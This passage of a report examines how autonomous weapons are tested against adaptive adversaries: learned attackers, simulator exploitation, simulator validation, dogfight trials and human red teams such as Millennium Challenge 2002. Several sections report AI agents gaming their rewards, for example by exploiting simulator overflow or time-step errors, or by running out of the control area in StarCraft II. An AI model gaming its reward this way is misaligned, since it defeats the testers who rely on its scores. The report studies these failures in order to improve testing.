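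Bighashdel and colleagues explain that researchers who simulate evolution met the same difficulty. A population would lose a trait that was no longer useful, then need it again later. One remedy was to keep an archive of old strategies. With an archive, a new interceptor policy has to cope with decoys even when no current attacker uses them.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft program, with a more elaborate form of self-play called a league. The main agents, which were meant to become good at the whole game, played against themselves and saved copies of earlier players. The developers also trained exploiters, some to beat the current main agents and others to find weaknesses across the whole league. The main agents then had to remove the weaknesses that exploiters found, so an exploiter could be useful without being a good all-round player. The developers sometimes reset exploiters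 to a policy learned from human games, which gave them a chance to find new weaknesses.

A weapons tester can use exploiters without the rest of the league. The tester freezes the weapon and trains each exploiter against it separately. One exploiter might have many cheap drones, another a few fast ones, and a third a jammer. If the developers ran a full league while building the weapon, the exploiters from that league are a poor choice for the final test because the weapon has already learned to beat them.

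### Evidence from cyber defence

Automated defence of computer networks is closer to a weapons test than Go is. The defender sees only part of what is happening, must choose actions during an attack, and faces an attacker with specific targets. Researchers have also tested the same defenders against both scripted attackers and attackers trained by machine learning.

Scripted attackers used to be the norm. In the CAGE Challenge 2 contest, teams submitted agents to defend a simulated network against three attackers. Two of the attackers followed fixed rules and the third did nothing. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined the agents that finished first and third. The two agents defended in quite different ways, with the third-placed one relying mainly on decoys, but the attackers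 behaved much the same against both.

The attackers also wasted between 40% and 45% of their attempts to gain full control of a machine on machines they already controlled. The winning defender spent about 56% of its actions trying to remove intruders, and almost none of these actions had any effect. A defender can evidently win such a contest with a very inefficient policy, and the scores do not show whether a more capable attacker would exploit that inefficiency.

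Nyberg and colleagues tested how a change of attacker affects trained defenders. They trained the defenders against attackers that followed three simple policies, searching the network at random, breadth first or depth first. In simulations with a few false and missed alarms, the best learned defender did slightly better than a simple hand-written rule. They then tested the defenders against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which was not used in their training. All the defenders, including the hand-written rule, did significantly worse.

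The learned attacker favoured a route through software vulnerabilities, which was faster and triggered fewer alarms. The three simple attackers used the available routes about equally. In the earlier tests, a statistical analysis found that changing which simple attacker the defender faced had no significant effect, and that only the false and missed alarms mattered. A tester who used only those three attackers could have concluded that the enemy's tactics made little difference.

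The learned attacker had not trained against these defenders either, and one that had might have done more damage. Nyberg and colleagues ran the comparison only in simulation and did not check it on the realistic network. They also gave the attacker the same priorities as the defender, which a real intruder may not share.

Masukawa and colleagues did train an attacker against the defenders themselves. Their system, Trident, uses a language model to plan an attack from a summary of earlier attempts. A second model turns the plan into a program that attacks a frozen defender in the simulator, and the result is the planner's reward. They compared Trident with the simulator's scripted attacker and with a plain reinforcement learning attacker that chose one action at a time. The table shows the average scores of four defenders in CAGE 4, a later simulation of a military network. Lower scores are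 worse for the defender.

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Plain learned attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

Trident increased the defenders' losses by 628% on average, ranging from 138% for HMARL4, which was already doing badly, to 930% for GNN. The same planning model without training increased losses by 183%, so training accounted for much of the effect. In CyberWheel, the defender's score fell from 4,575 against the scripted opponent to 36 against Trident, whose programs had learned to abandon machines that looked like decoys after repeated failures.

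The plain learned attacker gave a misleading result for HMARL4. It did only a third as much damage as the script, so a tester who relied on it would have rated HMARL4 about as highly as GNN, even though HMARL4 was the weakest of the four against both other attackers. In CyberWheel, however, the plain attacker reduced the defender's score to −66, slightly lower than Trident did. No single training method found the strongest attack in every case, which is a good reason to use more than one.

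These numbers also remain lower bounds. Trident's reward counted events related to the defender's score, such as taking control of a machine, but not the score itself. An attacker trained directly on that score might do better.

### When the opponent finds nothing

If a learned adversary beats the weapon, the testers can examine a recording of the failure. If it never wins, the weapon is not necessarily robust, because the reward may have been too rare or the curriculum may have become difficult too quickly. The adversary can also get stuck with a mediocre policy that every small change makes worse, even though a very different policy would win.

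In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and repair, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had relatively little success against the versions of KataGo they trained on, so those versions looked robust. The attacker from round 9 then beat every version, even when KataGo used a lot of search. The researchers concluded that the three versions had been no more robust than the last one and that the training of those three attackers had stalled.

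Bighashdel and colleagues describe a cautious wording for cases where no player can find a better response with the computation available. The analyst says only that the equilibrium was not refuted with those resources. Weapons testers could similarly report that they found no successful attack with a given amount of training, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

Testers can use some simple checks to detect poor training. A properly trained adversary should do at least as much damage as any scripted opponent with the same equipment and information, since it could in principle copy the script. The plain attacker fails this check against HMARL4, so testers would know that something was wrong even if they had not seen Trident. Testers can also repeat the training with different random starting points. If only one run in five finds a weakness, a single run could easily have missed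 it.

A more direct check is to plant a weakness. The testers copy the weapon's software and add a fault, such as a rule that makes the interceptor ignore any drone that has circled twice at the edge of its range. People who don't know what the fault is then train an adversary against the copy, using the same method and amount of computation as against the real weapon. If the adversary doesn't learn to circle twice, its failure to beat the real weapon is weak evidence that the weapon lacks such faults. Software engineers similarly insert errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them.

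Suppose three of ten training runs find the planted fault. If the runs are independent, the chance that five runs would all miss a fault of the same difficulty is about 17% (0.7⁵), and testers would need nine runs to bring that chance below 5%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the 30% rate, so a careful tester would plan for more than nine.

The difficulty of the planted fault matters more than the arithmetic. An adversary may quickly find a gap in the radar coverage and still miss a weakness that takes a long sequence of moves to exploit, like the one used in the ring attack on KataGo. Testers should therefore plant several faults, including some that require deception or patience to exploit. They can also use an old version of the weapon with a real fault that the developers have since fixed. This is more realistic than an invented fault but favours the kinds of weakness that people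 have already found.

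## Opponents that exploit the simulator

A learned adversary that often wins may have found an error in the simulation instead of a weakness in the weapon, in which case its tactic would fail in the real world. This is called simulator exploitation, and it is common because training rewards both kinds of win equally.

All simulators contain errors. Some errors help the attacker and others help the defender, so they may partly cancel out in a test with fixed scenarios. They are less likely to cancel out against a learning agent, because it keeps any action that scores well, even if the action does so only because of an error. New runs can correct the bias from picking the lowest of several noisy scores, but they can't correct this bias, because the simulator repeats the same error.

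An adversary can exploit even a small error in the simulator. Suppose the interceptor drone's simulator checks positions every tenth of a second, and records an interception if the two drones are within 2 metres of each other at a check. Drones that meet head-on at a combined 100 metres per second move 10 metres relative to each other between checks, and are close enough for only 4 of those metres, so the simulator misses 60% of perfect interceptions. At a combined 30 metres per second it would miss none, so tests with slow drones would not reveal the problem. A learned adversary could easily discover that it often escapes by charging at the interceptor.

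### Cases from simulation research

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' own accounts of programs that imitate evolution by copying the best solutions with random changes. In 1997, one such program designed the controls for a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. Its designs scored almost perfectly nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a braking force larger than the largest number the simulator could store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

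In another case, a simulator of soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer parts, to save computation. The robots evolved to have only a few parts, which let them sink into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, and the robots used the energy from the push to move.

An agent can also exploit a poor model of its enemy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, which would not work in the real game. A weapon trained against a simulated enemy could likewise learn a defence that is useless against a real one.

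Agents may not discover these errors until late in training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. After several rounds of legitimate strategies and counter-strategies, the seekers learned to "surf" over walls on a box, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. A simulator that has caused no trouble so far may still contain an error that a better-trained agent will exploit.

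### Three kinds of win

Suppose three learned adversaries each beat the interceptor in 40% of simulated engagements. The identical scores could have quite different causes:

| What the attackers do | Cause of the win | What the testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fly two drones so close together that the interceptor tracks them as one | A real weakness of the weapon | Have the developers fix the weapon |
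| Charge at the interceptor and pass through it between two position checks | An error in the simulation | Correct the simulator and train the adversary again |
| Turn thirty drones at the same instant, using the interceptor's exact position | A tactic that works but that no real force could carry out | Record what an enemy would need, and review it as enemy equipment improves |

Some wins are hard to classify. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 student contest in a form of tic-tac-toe played on an unlimited board. One program learned to place its mark extremely far away, and its opponents crashed because they ran out of memory trying to store the larger board. The fault was in the opposing programs, although the win resembles an exploit of the simulation. If an enemy's radio signals could make a weapon's software run out of memory, that would be a real weakness.

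### Sorting the wins

Testers should watch the recordings before they look at the scores, because scores can be misleading. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were being trained to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in program took over and fought for them. Their rewards had been rising, and the researchers had thought that training was going well.

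The next step is to replay the adversary's win in a more detailed simulator. A small difference, such as the interceptor turning slightly earlier, can stop an exact replay from reproducing the win, so the adversary needs some freedom to adjust. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a method that starts training just before the end of a known failure of the system under test and moves the starting point back step by step. The adversary can adapt its moves to the new simulator, and testers can reject a spurious failure with little computation.

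Testers can also use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a driving system's failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This works if the simulators have different errors. If all three gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the interceptor's position, a tactic that relied on this knowledge could succeed in all of them even though no enemy could use it.

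Testers then vary the parameters they are unsure about, such as the delay in the attackers' radio link, across their plausible range. If the attack works with a delay of 0.1 seconds but not 0.2, and nobody knows the real delay, the testers need better information about the radio. If the attack stops working when they shorten the simulator's time step, its earlier success was almost certainly a simulator error, because the time step corresponds to nothing in the real world.

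Experts also need to judge whether a real force could carry out the tactic. Pilots, radar engineers and intelligence analysts know about limits that are missing from the simulator. In the 2018 collection, a program designed an excellent optical system that included a lens more than 20 metres thick. But experts can dismiss a valid solution because it looks strange. One research team thought a simulated six-legged robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, until the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Experts should therefore have to name the physical limit, equipment or missing information that rules a tactic out.

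The last step is to reproduce the win with real equipment. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a project that found failures of small drones in simulation and then tried to repeat them in flight. The flights confirmed that findings carried over, but two failures did not match the simulation. The main problems were in how the simulator handled geofences (virtual boundaries a drone must not cross) and the drone's emergency actions. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a live test is evidence only for the conditions it compares. A successful attack by two real drones in daylight does not confirm that a simulated attack by thirty at night would work.

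### False alarms and false confidence

If testers mistake a simulator error for a real weakness, the developers may spend months on a fault that does not exist, or make the weapon worse at something else. Such false alarms also damage the testers' credibility. In one case from the 2018 collection, physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the program broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

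The opposite mistake is false confidence in the weapon. Testers may dismiss a real weakness as a simulator error, or the simulator may hide the weakness from the adversary. Once an adversary can win through a simulator error, further training may also do little to make it find other weaknesses. If testers discard those wins without correcting the error and retraining the adversary, the weapon will look robust even though it hasn't been properly tested.

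*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) measured both mistakes with a real self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. About 2% violated the safety requirement, which was a minimum distance between car and pedestrian. They then ran seven of the scenarios on a test track:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Runs that violated the requirement |
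|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, in some cases narrowly | 15 | 1 |

The two "unsafe" scenarios that produced the five violations, including a collision, also produced the three safe runs that look like false alarms. A tester who made only one run would have had a 3 in 8 chance of dismissing a real problem. With three independent runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

The single violation in a "safe" scenario may matter more. If five-eighths of all the simulated failures were real, the simulation found about 16 real failures. If just 1% of the scenarios that it passed would also fail in reality, it missed about 13. (The 1% is an assumption. The track tests cannot establish the true figure, because they were few and deliberately included scenarios close to failure.)

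Sorting only the adversary's wins cannot reveal real failures that the simulator missed. *SimFusion* (2026), a method that combines a simple simulator with a detailed one, treats failures missed by the simple simulator as more serious than spurious ones. Testers should therefore also replay some of the engagements that the weapon won.

### How the Pentagon approves a simulator

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), sets the rules for models that support the department's decisions. Verification checks that a model matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

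In the interceptor's case, verification would confirm that the program checks positions every tenth of a second, as its designers specified. Validation should reveal that this is too slow for fast drones, if someone compares the simulator with real ones. An accreditation for estimating results against slow, scripted attackers would not cover training a learned adversary, which may use speeds and manoeuvres absent from the scripts.

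A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies when simulated results replace required live data. Testers must state the range of conditions over which they will validate the model, and compare its predictions with live tests. They must not validate it with the data they used to build it. Where they have no live data, they can use other evidence, such as expert review or a more detailed model, but the missing data may prevent accreditation.

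To guard against exploitation, the simulator could flag every moment when an engagement leaves the validated range of speeds, distances or sensor conditions. Testers would then first examine the wins that depend on those moments.

### Why an enemy is harder to validate than physics

A simulated enemy is harder to check against reality than a simulated flight. Engineers can fly a drone a hundred times in the same wind and compare its path with the simulated one, but they can't make an enemy commander repeat a decision. Few records of such decisions exist, especially ones involving a new weapon, and in peacetime an enemy has good reason to hide its tactics.

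Suppose analysts have records of 12 enemy attacks on similar bases. If they use eight to build a model of the enemy's choices, only four remain to validate it. A model that is right 47% of the time would predict all four correctly about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect result would be weak evidence. The enemy may also change its tactics after the validation, whereas the drone's aerodynamics will stay the same.

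Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model of foreign forces and their capabilities is valid. It can check a simulated radar's range against intelligence about the real radar, but it has much less information for checking a simulated commander's choices.

Testers need a valid model of what the enemy will choose if they want to predict how many attacks the interceptor will stop in its first month. A learned adversary that searches for weaknesses does not have to predict those choices, but it must use only the speeds, sensors, communications and numbers of drones that a real enemy could have. Testers can check those limits more easily than a model of the enemy's choices, and the limits usually change more slowly than tactics. Because the adversary does not predict the enemy's choices, its win rate is a poor estimate of how often a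 real enemy would win.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

Air combat shows how much can depend on such limits. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams trained their programs in a common simulator, which ran much faster than real time. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger. The AI won 5–0, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, the pilot never fired a shot.

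The AI had what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", meaning that it knew the exact state of both aircraft without having to detect its opponent with radar or cameras. The organisers tried to give Banger matching information on a virtual reality display, but he had to read it while flying, whereas the AI received the numbers directly. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which had entered a rival program, noted that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. The defence news site C4ISRNET criticised the conditions as unrealistic and quoted a DARPA fighter pilot who limited the success to "this specific scenario".

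Heron's AI won mainly through very accurate head-on gun attacks, which fighter pilots do not normally attempt. The AI had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe in training, according to The Washington Times (2024). An enemy's uncrewed aircraft could still use the tactic, because it could accept a risk of collision that a pilot would not. The AI's perfect information is a stronger reason to doubt that the tactic would work outside the simulator. Repeating the fights with realistic sensor errors and delays would show how many of the head-on shots still hit.

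The trials also provide little evidence about performance against an adaptive opponent. Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight by manoeuvring aggressively to avoid the early head-on attacks. He still lost, but he was starting to adapt when the contest ended, and five fights are too few to tell whether he would have found a better response.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA's next programme put AI agents into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated adversaries and simulated weapons, with a safety pilot aboard to take control if necessary. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

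DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the aircraft had made 21 test flights for the programme by September 2023, when it first flew against a crewed F-16. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force laboratory involved said who won. The flights are therefore good evidence that an AI can control a real fighter in a dogfight, but not that the 5–0 result would carry over to real flight.

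Once the agents moved from simulation to flight, they had to work within safety rules, and the aircraft had a safety trip system to guard against dangerous manoeuvres. A human operator locked onto the target while the AI flew. The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. That figure is a poor measure of the simulator's errors because it does not separate corrections from new features and safety work.

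*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller for smaller aircraft that initially received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In real flights, the controller ran continuously while a human operator switched its authority over the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded any value used in training, and the controller behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had not been useful. They also varied the simulated flight model by up to 30% during training, which made the controller less sensitive to differences between the model and the real aircraft.

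A learned opponent may have the same problems. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a pursuing drone and an evading drone against each other, using a flight model based on real data. The policies were still sensitive to errors in values such as mass and motor limits. Some also failed, or even crashed, when an opponent hovered or flew erratically.

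In 2026, the X-62A began to find its own targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that its AI completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, in tests that ended in April. The AI locked onto the T-38 on its own, using live data from an infrared sensor. This removes the AI's most important artificial advantage in the 2020 trials, at least for this task. But the tests were intercepts rather than dogfights, and the magazine does not say how hard the T-38's pilots tried to escape. Engineers are now installing a new radar, and more elaborate flight tests are due to resume in early 2027.

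## Human red teams and opposing forces in live tests

Live tests avoid the simulator's errors, but they show little about adaptation unless the people playing the enemy can choose what to do and change their minds. Testers allow them very different amounts of freedom.

### Scripts, free play and dedicated opponents

In a scripted test, the red team follows instructions, such as flying three drones at the base from the north at a height of 100 metres. The tester can repeat the same attack to compare two versions of the weapon's software. But the red team can't use anything it notices. If its pilots see that the interceptor always turns left after a miss, they must still follow the script and fly in from the north.

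In free play, the red team pursues a goal, such as hitting the runway, by any means within the rules. The tester gives up control over which conditions occur and how often. The rules can remove a tactic without anyone intending it. If a safety rule bans flying below 50 metres, for example, the red team may never try the low approach that defeats the interceptor's behaviour 1.

A dedicated opposing force is a unit whose regular job is to play the enemy, like the one at the US Army's National Training Center in California. It can follow a script or play freely, and it knows the enemy's equipment and tactics far better than soldiers who fill the role for a week. *OPFOR Lessons Learned*, an old volume for US military trainers, warns that units without practice against a realistic opposing force may find the centre "a painful experience". Such a force is expensive. It also loses some realism because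 it knows its training ground better than most enemies would know a battlefield, and it may settle into habits that no real enemy has.

### What makes a defeat useful as evidence

Suppose a red team attacks a base twelve times and gets past the interceptor five times. With invented figures, the log might look like this:

| Sorties | Tactic | Attacks that got through | Why the red team moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
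| 1–4 | Medium-height approach | 0 of 4 | It never worked |
| 5–6 | Decoys | 1 of 2 | No decoys left |
| 7–12 | Low approach | 4 of 6 | The test ended |

The overall rate of 42% does not match the rate in any of the three stages. Without the last column, an analyst could conclude that the red team stopped using decoys because it had found something better, even though an enemy with more decoys might have kept using them. The order also matters, because the pilots may have flown low so successfully only because they had already watched the interceptor six times.

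Observers should ask the red team after each sortie why it chose its tactics, since people easily remember a lucky guess as a plan. They should also log every red-team request that the controllers (the staff who run the test and rule on its results) refuse, because the weapon has not been tested against those tactics.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) recommends similar discipline for attacks on AI. The red team and the system's owner first agree on the scope and the rules of engagement. Afterwards, the team reports its actions, assumptions and anything it could not test thoroughly, and the owner can retest the system with its fixes. The researchers tried the method on an uncrewed boat used by the Royal Navy and found many vulnerabilities. They published only highlights, partly to protect confidential information, so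 outsiders cannot follow the full sequence of attacks.

### The Marines and the robot

A small DARPA trial shows how free play can expose weaknesses that a designed experiment would probably miss. Engineers were developing software to detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, Marines walked around in front of a robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers made it a game that any Marine could win by reaching the robot undetected and touching it.

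Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, in which eight Marines approached a robot in a test and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and DARPA's Phil Root recalled that "You could hear them giggling the whole time". One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

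Planners testing this software would probably have varied the distance, the light and the walking speed, but few would have included somersaulting.

The trial is still weak evidence of how well the software worked. Software that detected 30% of such attempts would miss eight in a row about 6% of the time, and more often if Marines who moved in pairs tended to succeed or fail together. Task & Purpose gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally on the seventh day, so it is hard to tell how much the disguises helped. If the Marines had also provided the training data, they had the advantage of knowing that it showed only people walking. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has advanced a long way since.

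### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over an opposing force concerns Millennium Challenge, a three-week American exercise in the summer of 2002. It tested warfighting concepts, not an autonomous weapon, but its records show with unusual clarity how controllers can take away a red team's freedom.

Congress ordered the Millennium Challenge exercise, which cost $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. The scenario pitted the US military, as envisioned for 2007, against a country widely understood to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force. General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, promised "free play" and said the opposing force could win. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of both sides.

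In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper explains why he attacked when he did. He had concluded from an American ultimatum and the movement of ships that an invasion was coming. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the planned number of his aircraft rehearsed a strike over land, and the US side did not react. Early the next morning, a second group of amphibious ships passed through the strait, and he decided to strike first.

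Van Riper's forces fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper recalled that the attack was over in five or ten minutes. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they based the number on how many ships the US side needed to continue.

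Van Riper also listed the limits on his force and rated how much each would affect the assessment of the ideas under test. These were among the most important:

| Limit on the opposing force | Reason the controllers gave | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| No attacks on US forces deploying before the exercise began | The US side could not adjust its orders during that period | Moderate |
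| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the enemy commander; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Exercise director gives orders to the force from 29 July | Live landings had to go ahead | Very significant |

After 29 July, the controllers had the opposing force switch on air-defence radars so that US forces could find and destroy them. When US planners could not gather enough strength to retake four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. US sensors failed to find the simulated enemy commander, so the controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Van Riper had stepped down as commander of the opposing force six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

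In September 2002, Kernan replied to the criticism in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. He said that the event was an experiment to try out concepts, and that Van Riper had treated it as an ordinary exercise. The large transport aircraft for the live landings were available for only 36 hours. If an enemy contaminated a landing area with chemicals, a real commander would wait or land elsewhere, but the experiment had no time to wait and few other places to land. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, though he regretted using the words "free play".

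He also gave reasons to doubt the naval defeat. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet there too, although the Navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. Staff had switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept attacking civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report describes another simulation error that prevented some US missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that the fleet would have lost only one fewer ship. This check does not correct for the fleet's position or for the missing defences against other missiles. The opposing force may therefore have benefited from errors in the simulation, as a learned adversary can, and the number of ships lost is weak evidence of how many a real fleet would lose.

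Part of the result does not depend on those errors. An intelligence summary from 15 July had noted enemy training for near-simultaneous missile strikes on an important US ship, yet the attack surprised the US side. The US commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, called the losses "a disaster, from which we all learned a great lesson". He later set up at least 20 red teams.

Refloating the fleet was defensible, because testers need to reset and try again, and the live forces were waiting. Zenko makes a similar case in Jones, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The later restrictions are a more serious problem, because they made the eventual US victory nearly worthless as evidence of performance against an adaptive enemy. Zenko quotes the official U.S. Joint Forces Command report as saying that "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state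 was scripted", although the report opens by describing the exercise as the most realistic assessment of its concepts so far.

*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) says that teachers of wargaming use Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a wargame. Anderson had been on the red team. A better plan would have let free play finish in simulation, recorded the result, and then reset everything for the live landings. Kernan later favoured a similar approach, saying he would prefer to test such concepts in simulation, where staff can stop, go back and rerun events.

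### Who fights back in recent American tests

The largest recent test of small attack drones was Gauntlet 2, which took place in Colorado in late summer 2026. It is part of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap drones that fly into their targets. Military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). All 11 types in the long-range part reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10.

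The conditions planned for the second Gauntlet were also harder. According to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*, drones in the first Gauntlet looked for stationary targets, and the long-range mission involved no jamming. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), which contains the official rules for the second, called for moving targets, jamming and loss of satellite navigation. Companies would not know the full scenarios in advance. The programme encouraged autonomous features, such as continuing a mission after losing the operator's signal, but did not require them.

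Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes the planned missions as unscripted. A mission can be called unscripted even if only the drone operators are free to decide how to find and hit a target, while the target follows a fixed route. The rules' sections on scenarios and scoring do not mention an opposing force or explain whether the jamming crew could change its methods after seeing what worked. Harper's account of the results does not mention an active opponent either, and the government said it would keep its scoring method private.

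The qualifying round for Gauntlet 2 drew 49 companies, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Drones for close-quarters attacks had to fly into a building amid signals that imitated a city's ordinary radio noise. This is a realistic difficulty, but ordinary radio noise does not adapt to a drone as an enemy would. Under the rules, the test environment in the third phase "may include" defences against drones, which could give an opponent a larger role.

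Falcon Peak 26.2, an exercise in Arizona in September 2026, tested counter-drone defences. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes separate trials for interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors. At least 20 companies took part, and there were between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. If that was the total for all companies, they averaged at most 1.5 each.

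The attacking drones stood in for those that cartels fly near the Mexican border. Vincent does not report who flew them, or whether the pilots changed their approach when the defenders succeeded. At an earlier Army event with a similar format, drones of more than a dozen types made mock attack runs against 17 companies' equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology*. Using many types of drone makes a test more varied, but not necessarily adaptive. The next demonstration in the Falcon Peak series will be in an urban area, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*.

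Even less is public about the opponent in Emerald Flag, an Air Force exercise. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes it as a chance to test how autonomous fighter drones work with crewed aircraft. Testers can measure this teamwork without an enemy, so the stated aim does not show whether anyone tried to disrupt it.

A trial in Alaska in June 2025 shows how adaptation can be one-sided. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, invited five companies to fly their equipment against simulated enemy jammers. Most struggled at first, and several improved over the four days. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that officials wanted to see whether the companies could return the next day with a better solution. The article doesn't describe any similar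 effort by the people running the jammers to improve their methods, as a jamming crew in Ukraine would if its methods stopped working.

The published evidence does not show that any of the weapons in these events faced an adaptive adversary. But all the events may have had more active opponents than the public accounts describe, since militaries have reasons to keep red-team tactics secret.

### Why live red teams fall short

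Safety rules prevent red teams from using some of the tactics an enemy would be most likely to use. Jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, so American testers need permission for it. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, an official on the drone programme described coordination with the aviation and communications regulators as slow and offered no near-term solution. A red team that needs advance approval for its signals will find it hard to improvise between sorties.

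Testers can sometimes avoid a safety limit by attacking a substitute. Walter and colleagues put a mock-up of the Royal Navy boat's AI software on another vessel, the Yellow Tin, and attacked its collision model. This reduced the risk of serious damage while keeping real waves, light and reflections in the test. How well the result applies to the original depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

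Small drones are cheap enough to test in large numbers, whereas Millennium Challenge had to fit around aircraft that the military needed elsewhere. At the prices in the Gauntlet 2 rules, $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,250 for its munition, 60 one-way sorties would use up $465,000 of equipment. Skilled opponents and range time are harder to get. A programme can therefore fly hundreds of sorties against the same few red teams and learn much less than one would expect from the number of flights.

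Those teams usually come from the same military as the testers and share its assumptions. During Millennium Challenge, the controllers assumed that once US strikes destroyed parts of the enemy's communications network, the enemy would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which US forces could intercept. Van Riper's force instead used couriers and signalled to aircraft with lights from control towers. The controllers accepted this only after detailed briefings. If the opposing force had shared their assumption, nobody would have noticed it. Testers could recruit some opponents from outside, such as hobby drone pilots or veterans of other armies, though secrecy would limit what these recruits could learn about the weapon.

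Commanders and programme managers also have reasons to want a test to succeed. In a 2001 exercise, controllers told Van Riper that US forces had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the US commander never knew where they were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its concepts, according to Zenko. Red teams can have an agenda too. Van Riper was already a prominent critic of the ideas Millennium Challenge was supposed to test, and he set out to expose their weaknesses.

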